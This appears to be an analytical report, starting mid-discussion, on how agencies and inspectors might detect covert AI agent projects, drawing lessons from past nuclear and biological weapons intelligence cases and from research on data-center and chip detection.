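The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the attack. That contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's 25-kilogram figure for one bomb, although Iran would normally enrich it further before using it in a weapon. The estimate of the stock came from years of measurements at declared plants. Satellites can show craters, new tunnels and trucks, but they cannot weigh uranium or show what is inside a sealed container. The stock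 was also small enough to move by road.

An early DIA assessment, which leaked within days of the strikes, suggested that they had set Iran's nuclear program back by months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities. Both may have been partly right, since a state can lose a large enrichment plant but keep the material and skills to run a small one.

Bollfrass's findings suggest that estimates of Iran will become less accurate the longer inspectors are absent. Agencies still know what Iran had in June 2025 and much about its scientists and suppliers. They know less about where the uranium is now, and less still about what Iran's leaders will decide to do with it. Murphy reported in 2026 that the IAEA had made progress in its Syrian investigation but none in Iran, so outsiders cannot yet check intelligence agencies' conclusions about the missing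 uranium.

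## What has been measured about finding hidden AI projects

Researchers could score nuclear estimates because they had both the judgments and the outcomes. They have neither for hidden AI projects, so almost all the direct evidence comes from open research on what outsiders can see. Most of that research concerns data centers, which house the chips used to train and run AI models.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, examined how small a facility can get before outsiders can no longer find it. They measured size in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. They concluded that if nobody is hiding anything, outsiders can still find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts. Detection weakens sharply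 below that size. They could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

Those are small shares of the world's AI computing capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. A facility with 10,000 would hold less than 0.1% of that total, and one with 100,000 would hold less than 1%.

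### Why 10 megawatts matters

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment that removes it. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what that equipment looks like at different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Very large buildings |
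| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, shaped like long boxes | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A few outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | Ordinary commercial buildings of many kinds |

A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so the facility's row of tall towers would be unusual beside a fairly small building. A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents has no such towers, and one of 100 looks like any other building from the outside.

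Electricity records offer another way to search, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night and most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hostile government would not let utilities hand over their records, and the records leave out any site that generates its own power.

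Other kinds of technical collection look weaker still. The distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the cables between the chips, so intercepting a facility's outside communications would reveal little of it. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about an underground site but are no use for searching a country.

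A 10-megawatt facility, which is at the edge of visibility, will also be able to do more computing as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data center in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, or roughly 8,400 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts. Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI computing, projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many.

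### One small test

The only direct test supporting the 10-megawatt threshold used a program, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of those four was a small university cluster.

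Four misses are too few to show how bad detection is for small facilities. A program that finds 30 percent of them would still miss four in a row about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and one that finds half would do so about 6 percent of the time. The sample had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail. The strength of the evidence from the perfect score above 10 megawatts depends on how many facilities it covers. If it covers ten, the score would still be compatible with a program that misses a quarter of facilities that size.

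Data on cooling equipment point to the same range, which makes the line more believable than the test alone would. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

A search program also needs a very low false alarm rate, because hidden data centers would be even rarer than the drug users in McClelland's example. In a country with a million commercial buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore suggest using satellites as a first filter, then looking for other evidence about the flagged sites.

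All of this assumes that the owner does not attempt any disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten call concealment under-investigated, and their range of 10,000 to 100,000 is a judgment, not an experimental result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers both hidden and declared facilities. It lists infrared images, news reports, social media posts and the sales records of data center suppliers as ways to find a hidden site, and recommends combining these with inspections of suspicious places. It also says that inspections would have difficulty with a well-hidden site that has strong security.

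### What public records reveal about 20 million chips

Epoch AI ran a much larger search of public sources. It looked for candidate facilities in published material and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located facilities that house about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (15 percent).

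Epoch looked only for large facilities that it could verify publicly, so 15 percent is not a detection rate. Much of the other 85 percent is in places Epoch did not try to find. The owners of the facilities it found had also left permits and company documents behind, which the owner of a covert project would avoid doing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases. The warning was about sites under 100 megawatts. Satellites are supposed to start having trouble only at 10 megawatts, so knowing which image to check is evidently much harder than recognizing a data center in it.

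Epoch did better at tracing ownership, connecting 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming a company, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases these figures on chip sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports, and assigns ownership informally. It could put a buyer who used an intermediary in the wrong category.

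Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster could be much smaller, since a million chips could be spread across a hundred facilities of 10,000 each. The bound also may not cover every secret project, because a company can run one on chips whose purchase is fully recorded. Knowing that 1.1 million chips went to China does little to help an agency that suspects the Chinese government.

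### Following the chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centers. Their main reasons are that the chip supply chain is narrow and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so no single site has to be large.

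Koopmanschap and Barten describe an AI chip supply chain that depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. Monitors could therefore register each new chip where it is made and follow it to an approved data center.

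Inspectors could start simply, by counting chips in data centers and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips whose location can be verified by how quickly they respond to servers in different parts of the world. That would avoid sending inspectors into buildings, but today's chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could trust the responses. Either method would give monitors a list of chips to sample, and the same kind of sampling lets the IAEA set a 90 percent goal at declared nuclear plants.

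Tracking chips from the factory doesn't cover those that customers already have. *Introducing Plan A*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates that under this agreement the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because big data centers are hard to hide and customer records lead to the rest.

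A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed version. The group thinks that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Of the 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, that would be 15,000 to 210,000, which overlaps with Koopmanschap and Barten's range for hidden facilities. The scenario itself has many more chips, and the same reader gives its median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

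The overlap is mildly reassuring, but both estimates are informed guesses. The AI Futures Project calls its work on covert projects its "current best guess" and says its team members had different intuitions. The interval also assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently. "Unambiguous" is a demanding standard, and the United States might strongly suspect a diversion well before it had proof.

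### Research and agents may need far fewer chips

A large training run needs a large facility, but much of the research that makes models better does not. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the technical innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3, from Meta, and V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. About half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Most people don't own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

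Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale, so developers have to test them on larger clusters. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations differs between small and large training runs. A secret laboratory could therefore collect promising ideas almost undetected, but would run a greater risk of detection when it tested which ones worked. How much a chip shortage would slow it down is still disputed.

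There is less evidence about turning an existing model into an autonomous agent. Developers usually do this through post-training, which is further training to change how a finished model behaves. A draft treaty by Scher and several colleagues would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole. The drafters chose this number as a cautious limit, not as a measurement of the compute an agent requires.

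Still, we can estimate what physical facilities such limits correspond to. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40 percent of that rate in practice, it completes about 10²¹ FLOP in a month. The table combines this rough figure with the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from published proposals.

| Total computing | H100s needed to finish in a month | Where the figure comes from |
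|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | Typical of the less demanding innovations in Barnett's study |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | Draft treaty's limit on post-training |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | The same draft's limit on training |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | Training limit in another proposal |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | Training limit in two further proposals |

A project that broke the strictest training limits would therefore need only a facility that satellites may well miss. If about 10²³ FLOP is enough to make a capable agent, a hundred chips in a container could do it in a month. If an agent takes a hundred times as much, the project would need 10,000 chips to finish in the same time and would be much easier to see. Nobody can say how detectable agent development is without knowing how much compute it takes, which will depend on how good the existing model is.

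Some agents need no extra training. A programmer can give a model tools and write software that keeps returning the results to it, so that it works through a long task by itself. Running the finished agent also takes chips, and a project running thousands of copies at once would be more visible than one that was only experimenting.

Two trends reduce the required size. Better algorithms need less computing for a given ability, and better distributed training methods let smaller sites work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a large training run split across sites with 5,000 chips each, all below Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold. They conclude that monitors facing a well-resourced state may have to watch even relatively small data centers.

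Hidden projects can also be detected through their staff. Scher's best estimate is that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, though the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. At the lower end, an agency could plausibly notice if a few dozen leading specialists stopped publishing or changed jobs. This kind of detection will become harder if AI systems take over most of the research, because there will be fewer employees whose job changes could be noticed, or who could talk to inspectors or become whistleblowers.

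### Knowing what a data center is for

Finding a facility answers only the first question in an intelligence estimate, whether something exists. For example, the Omaha site's location is public, and Epoch AI has estimated its power, cost (about $9 billion) and chip models, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". If outsiders can't be sure which part of Google uses an openly acknowledged data center, they are unlikely to learn from the same sources what Google trains there.

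Epoch AI reports that most frontier developers rent the chips they use, so ownership records do not show who is using them either. In September 2026 it began publishing estimates of use as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing that five of the largest developers devote to research, training and serving customers. These companies are well known, and the categories are so broad that "training" would cover both a narrow tool for reading X-rays and an agent that can run a business.

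Closer monitoring can help, but mostly with checking known chips rather than finding hidden projects. Scher and Thiergart examined how to verify that known chips are not performing a large training run. Power consumption and similar outside measurements would probably be unreliable if the chips' owner wanted to mislead inspectors. Checking is easier if inspectors can see the code temporarily, or rerun part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, though no such data center exists yet.

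They were more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but have only a slow link to the outside. That link can carry a model's answers to users, but not the large volumes of data that a distributed training run must exchange. This would help enforce a ban on large training runs, but an inspector could not use it to tell whether the model is a tool or an agent, because both run on the same chips and send out the same kind of data.

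To distinguish them, someone has to examine the model, the software around it or the tasks it performs. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure hardware that would let one country test another's model without copying it. Inspectors would also have to confirm that they had the model the developer actually used, and that their tests could reveal what it could do. Scher and Thiergart thought the science of such tests was still at an early stage. Inspectors can do none of this at a site they have not found, or where the owner refuses to let them in.

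### What agencies have disclosed about foreign AI

Intelligence agencies may be much better at finding hidden AI projects than open researchers. They can intercept communications, recruit people inside a project and buy commercial data that Epoch cannot afford. But there is little public evidence on how well they judge foreign AI, and most of it concerns related subjects.

DeepSeek's release of a powerful model in January 2025 could help test how well intelligence agencies forecast Chinese AI progress. According to *US warns of China AI, robot threat*, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, later recalled that the model rivaled leading American systems at a claimed fraction of the cost and shocked the market. He also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of American models. The market's surprise doesn't show that the agencies were surprised. To score them,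 outsiders would need an estimate from before the release of what Chinese developers could build and by when, and later estimates to see whether the agencies changed their minds. Even then, the episode would test how well they forecast progress by a company that announced its results, which is easier than finding a project that nobody has announced.

Testimony to Congress since then has been more about theft. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). This criticism is about protecting American secrets, but it may have some bearing on detection, since a covert project with a stolen model would not need to do its largest and most visible training run.

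The government is also building its own ability to measure AI. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains a transcript in which Representative Andy Ogles described an order that President Trump had signed that June. The order told three departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced AI, and a voluntary arrangement for the government to see frontier models early. Officials who have tested such models should be better at recognizing a foreign one, but the results will be secret.

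*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available but also flood agencies with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. It covers spying in general and does not estimate any country's AI.

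## What the weapons cases predict for covert AI agent development

Investigators and historians can explain fairly well why each search for a weapons program went as it did. Agencies should prepare for a similar result if the same cause exists in AI development, but otherwise the case is a poor guide.

| Case | Main cause of the result | What to expect if AI has the same cause |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Banned work went on inside institutes that also did permitted work | Agencies know of a laboratory long before they can show that it breaks the rules |
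| Iraq before 1991 | Iraq chose an enrichment method that analysts thought obsolete | Agencies watch the usual route and miss a project that takes another |
| Iraq in 2002 | Analysts were afraid of repeating an earlier miss | A false alarm follows the first serious surprise |
| Al-Kibar | The outside of the building did not reveal its purpose | Agencies see the site a year or more before they identify it |
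| Libya | One network supplied most of the program | Agencies learn of purchases early but overrate the buyer |

One case can't establish a rule, so each entry in the last column is only a starting point.

### Banned work inside permitted work

The cause of the Biopreparat miss also exists in AI, where the same chips and engineers can produce a tool or an agent. In an article for War on the Rocks, Mark Daley borrows a comparison from the researchers Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter may hold beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon. Daley places a large AI cluster between the two because it is conspicuous but may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs at the same time. The fermenter is the closer comparison for a rule about agents, because the size of a data center doesn't show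 how independently its models act.

Access for inspectors could make a large difference. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet institutes, but an AI agreement could put inspectors inside known developers. Scher's catalog of possible mechanisms includes full-time auditors, tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities, and an AI system that screens all of a developer's code for banned research. There is a precedent for full-time auditors, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Code screening is less proven, and inspectors would have to be sure that they were seeing all the code and that nobody could trick the screening system. Still, a known company under such supervision would probably find it much harder to hide a project for 18 years than Biopreparat did.

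Where inspectors have no access, agencies will again depend on insiders, and there may be more of them in AI. *Espionage in Our AI Future* reports that many potential sources in AI have mixed feelings about their work, partly because of the dangers they think AI poses. Governments could also pay them to come forward. Scher's model for this is an American program that pays financial whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

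*Espionage in Our AI Future* warns that intelligence officers without basic training in AI may come across valuable information and not report it, because nobody has told them it matters.

### A route that analysts have dismissed

Most proposals for monitoring AI concentrate on large training runs, so a project that didn't need one could go unnoticed, much as Iraq's calutrons did. Readers debated this possibility in a discussion of *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario that includes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. One reader thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and said the plan did too little to stop them. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* likewise thought that sudden improvements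 requiring far less computing than the leading developers use are rare.

None of them offered much evidence, but the skeptics are probably right that such a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year. A ban would make it even less likely. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level.

But the Iraqi case did not involve a breakthrough. Iraq used calutrons, an old method that analysts overlooked because better ones existed. A covert AI project may also rely on a known method. A government could train an existing model further to act as an agent, which might take a hundredth of the computing of a large training run or less. Agencies that judge a project's seriousness by the size of its data center would probably miss it.

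### A false alarm after the first surprise

The overcorrection of 2002 followed a miss that agencies and their governments both accepted as a failure. No agency has publicly admitted to missing a secret AI project, so the prediction of a similar overcorrection applies only if one does. Many other conditions for a false alarm already exist, since evidence about small projects will usually be ambiguous and analysts can easily attribute a failed search to good hiding.

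False reports from human sources will also be easier to produce. Curveball had to invent his mobile weapons plants and keep his story straight through months of questioning. According to *Espionage in Our AI Future*, a language model can now generate plausible reports from a few names, an organization chart and a source's earlier statements. It can also produce fake photographs and documents, which in the past usually required an intelligence service's help.

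The same article describes an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and it predicts worse results in the field. Even 98 percent accuracy would leave the problem McClelland showed with drug tests. Suppose an agency has 1,000 sources, 20 of whom are fabricators, and the system correctly classifies 98 percent of each group. It would catch nearly all the fabricators but also accuse about 20 honest people. An agency that dropped everyone the system flagged could lose the one source who knew about a real project.

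### What a photograph of a data center can show

Analysts will probably recognize a large data center faster than they recognized the reactor at al-Kibar, because its cooling equipment is outside. They will have more trouble working out what it is being used for. Photographs from inside the Syrian building showed its purpose because a reactor vessel has few other uses, but racks of chips in a data center look the same whether they are training a tool or an agent.

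Physical samples would not help either. Baker notes that enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and he sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Agencies would need code, records or a person who could explain the work. Identifying a covert AI project could therefore take longer than the year or two that analysts spent looking at al-Kibar without understanding it.

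Outsiders also knew that the Al-Kibar reactor could make no plutonium until Syria had finished the cooling system and loaded the fuel, which gave them a visible deadline for acting. An agent project has no comparable stage visible by satellite, and closing the site may not end the project, because its owner may already have copied the model elsewhere.

### Access through the supplier

Intelligence on suppliers exposed Libya's program, and it is even easier to get for AI. Baker points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium and nuclear equipment. British and American spies had to penetrate Khan's network, but Nvidia and TSMC are legal businesses with ordinary customer records that a government can demand. *Introducing Plan A* describes the group's proposed licensing of chip customers as a tightening of what already exists, except that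 American and Chinese auditors would both take part.

This advantage applies mostly to newcomers. Libya had to buy its program from abroad, but a leading AI company or a major state already owns chips and can move some of them to secret work. Algorithms and stolen models don't need to be shipped, so agencies can't intercept them as they did the cargo on the BBC China. Scher suggests that agencies also watch financial records for unexplained hiring and chip rentals, and run sting operations against chip owners willing to rent to an illegal project.

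The Libyan case also predicts that analysts will overrate the buyer, but this prediction is less certain. Libya couldn't operate much of what it bought, whereas a buyer of AI chips may find capable models and software already available. Analysts who rely too heavily on the Libyan case could therefore underrate the buyer.

### What an alarm or an empty search is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain country has a secret agent project. It runs a search that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when no project exists. If the project would be large, the search has a 50 percent chance of finding it. Bayes' rule, which also lay behind the example of Iraq's mobile plants, gives the probability that the project exists after each result:

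After an alarm: (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.53

After an empty search: (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.055

If the project would be small, the search might find it only one time in ten:

After an alarm: (0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.18

After an empty search: (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.095

So an empty search roughly halves the government's suspicion of a large project but hardly changes its suspicion of a small one. The government would need about twelve empty searches for a small project to lower its suspicion as much as one does for a large project. Those searches would also have to be independent, and repeated passes by the same satellites over the same ordinary-looking roof wouldn't be. If the country is innocent, twelve searches have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

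An alarm about a small project is more likely to be false than true. An agency can get more convincing alarms from a source that seldom raises false ones, even if that source misses most projects. Insiders would be such a source if they reported only one small project in ten but wrongly accused an innocent country just 0.5 percent of the time.

| Search | Chance of finding a project | False alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
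|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| Small project | 10% | 5% | 18% | 9.5% |
| Small project, through insiders | 10% | 0.5% | 69% | 9.1% |

An insider's report is strong evidence of a secret program, though the absence of such reports still proves almost nothing. This fits the weapons cases, in which people from inside a program often turned a vague suspicion into a specific finding. Fabricators can do a lot of damage, because insider reports lose their value if their false alarm rate rises to that of the satellites.

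The results depend on the initial 10 percent, which is invented. If the government had started at 1 percent, an alarm about a large project would raise the probability only to 9 percent.

Researchers can at least try to base the starting figure for nuclear weapons on history, which they can't yet do for AI projects because there are no cases to count. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) assumed that states start secret weapons programs at a rate of one every 20 years, based on a 0.5 percent chance per year for each of about ten technically advanced states. As a check, they counted four major secret efforts that outsiders had uncovered since 1991. Two of these began before 1991, and the other two in 34 years give a rate close to their assumption, though the count leaves out any program that nobody has found.

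### Whether AI is harder to find than a weapons program

Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only data centers and chips leave a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

A member of the team behind *AI 2040* was more confident, telling a reader that outsiders would very likely detect a project the size of the scenario's covert Chinese one, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The scenario assumes that lie detectors and methods for checking AI work without exposing secrets will have improved greatly by 2040. Without these advances, the team member still expected detection but was less sure.

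These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern projects of very different sizes. Half a million H100-equivalents is five times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten thought a single facility would be hard to hide. The research that worries Scher may need fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A secret attempt to match the leading developers would probably resemble the larger project, while a secret attempt to turn an existing model into an agent could be much closer to the smaller one.

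Baker offers two reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed secret. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, so they have a motive to reveal the weapons once they have them. Of the ten states that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders or changed interests can also lead states to reveal old programs, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

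The first reason is weaker for AI agents, because an agent that writes software, plans military operations or breaks into computers can be useful to its owner even if no one else knows it exists. The second reason may hold, but a new government that opens the files a decade later would be too late to prevent much.

### Detection lag and the speed of AI

The shortest detection lags in the five cases were about five years for Libya and six for al-Kibar. Baker adds a case from the treaty that banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia of violating it about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. Testing seems to have lasted two more years, and five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough, since the United States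 caught the violation before Russia gained a substantial advantage.

Five years allows for much more change in AI than in a weapons program. In their fastest scenario, Allison and Herzog assumed that capabilities double every seven months, a pace that some AI abilities had reached by 2025. At that rate, capabilities would grow about 380-fold in five years. If they doubled every four months, they would grow more than 30,000-fold.

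But a covert project would not keep up with the whole industry. In *AI 2040*, the secret Chinese project gets 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them for AI research and development. The project needs more than ten years for work that the leading companies would have finished in about one because, according to a team member, computing power drives most progress and the project has very little of it. This explanation assumes that few of the leaders' new algorithms leak, which is one reason the plan relies on more chips rather than better algorithms for progress.

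A covert project's speed matters a lot because agencies have less time to find a faster project before it finishes. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of finding a project each year, so the average wait is five years. The chance that they find it within *n* years is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Time the project needs | Chance of finding it first |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% |
| 5 years | 67% |
| 14 years | 96% |

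The same agencies would almost always stop a slow project but usually fail to stop a fast one. Detecting a project several years late might be tolerable for a secret attempt at superintelligence with few chips, but almost certainly not for an agent built from an existing model, because that work could take only months.

### Private developers and missing inspections

Governments ran all five weapons programs, while private companies do most of the leading work on AI. Baker thinks the analogy still holds, since nuclear safeguards also apply to many private energy companies. Companies should be easier to police than the Soviet Union was, because they generally obey the law and can't close a city to outsiders or stop their employees from resigning. The weapons record is therefore most relevant to projects that a government runs or protects.

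Secrecy is less suspicious in private AI development than in state nuclear programs, because AI companies routinely hide their methods from competitors. States generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so Syria's concealment of al-Kibar was itself evidence against Syria.

The lack of declarations and inspections is a more serious objection. No treaty requires states to declare their AI projects or data centers, and estimates of nuclear programs were more accurate where inspections were stricter. Of the five cases, Biopreparat is the best guide to how a search would go without declarations and inspections, and the search for Biopreparat went badly.

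Declarations would help even if some states lied in them. If states had to declare every large cluster, an undeclared one would break the agreement whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to prove only that it existed, which is much easier than proving what its owner intended. Syria committed a violation by not declaring its reactor, although American analysts had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program. But such a rule could cover only facilities above some minimum size, and a small agent project might fall below it.

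Governments could start with modest verification. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Their first limits on nuclear arms had no inspections, because Soviet leaders feared espionage. Instead, each side watched the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

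Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show whether an AI system is a tool or an agent. Governments may also be less willing to accept inspectors than they were for nuclear weapons. Baker observed in 2023 that governments negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks of AI were still speculative.

### How more assurance exposes more secrets

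Daley's War on the Rocks article begins with the early 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify the ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of scientific calculation.

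He then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of computing. To check compliance, monitors collect records of how each side uses its chips. Over time, these records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is, or how quickly the country could mobilize its computing in a crisis. Better AI analysis would make violations easier to find, but it would also extract more secrets from the same records, including those a rival had stored years earlier. If the two sides respond by sharing less, they leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand more access.

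Daley's remedy is to design the monitoring so that it reveals only whether a country is complying and lets that country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. He also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress, but a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

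Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case since 1970 of the agency leaking safeguards information, although states had worried about industrial espionage from the start. That record is somewhat reassuring, but nuclear inspectors mostly count, weigh and sample material, which they can do without learning how to build a better centrifuge. Baker leaves open whether AI inspectors could protect secrets equally well.

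How much an inspection exposes probably depends on the rule. Counting chips exposes fairly little, but deciding whether a model is an agent requires examining the model or the software around it, which may be the developer's most valuable secret. Daley's problem is therefore worse for a ban on agents than for a limit on computing.

### When AI helps both the hider and the searcher

Allison and Herzog built a model of how AI might change the contest between states that hide nuclear programs and outsiders who look for them. They give the hiders' ability a score *P* and the searchers' ability a score *D*. The hiders start at 20 and improve smoothly toward a ceiling of 120, because commercial progress in AI and manufacturing keeps giving them better tools. The searchers start at 50 and improve in jumps, because governments have usually upgraded detection only after a crisis, as they did with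 the Additional Protocol after Iraq. The chance of detecting a program is

0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

Allison and Herzog's model tests three rates at which states get better at hiding bomb programs, with and without a crash program of three large improvements in detection, the first after one year. The chance of detecting an attempt falls as the hiding states catch up, but never below 10 percent. In some runs, more states attempt a bomb once hiding has become much easier. The table converts the results into the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

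| How fast the hiders' tools double | Ordinary detection | Crash program | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Crash program, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection works very well when progress is slow but poorly when it is fastest. In the fastest scenario, Allison and Herzog expect more from controls on exports and AI models, or from reducing states' desire for a bomb. They also find that when progress is rapid, improving detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than making the improvement twice as large.

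Allison and Herzog call the model a way to organize thinking, not a prediction, and its percentages deserve little weight. With the starting scores, the formula makes detection practically certain, which is hard to reconcile with the misses in the Soviet Union and Iraq. Allison and Herzog tuned the formula to the IAEA's goal of a 90 percent chance of detecting diverted material, but that goal covers declared sites, and the model is about secret ones. The formula is also very sensitive to the gap between the two sides' scores. The chance of detection is 98 percent when the searchers lead by ten points and 12 percent when the hiders do.

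The model's basic asymmetry probably applies to AI projects too. Developers have commercial reasons to keep getting more out of fewer chips, which also makes a secret project smaller, while governments may not pay for better monitoring until something goes wrong. Automating research could help either side. Scher notes that AI systems doing research would be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, but that inspectors with access could monitor them far more closely, because this raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.
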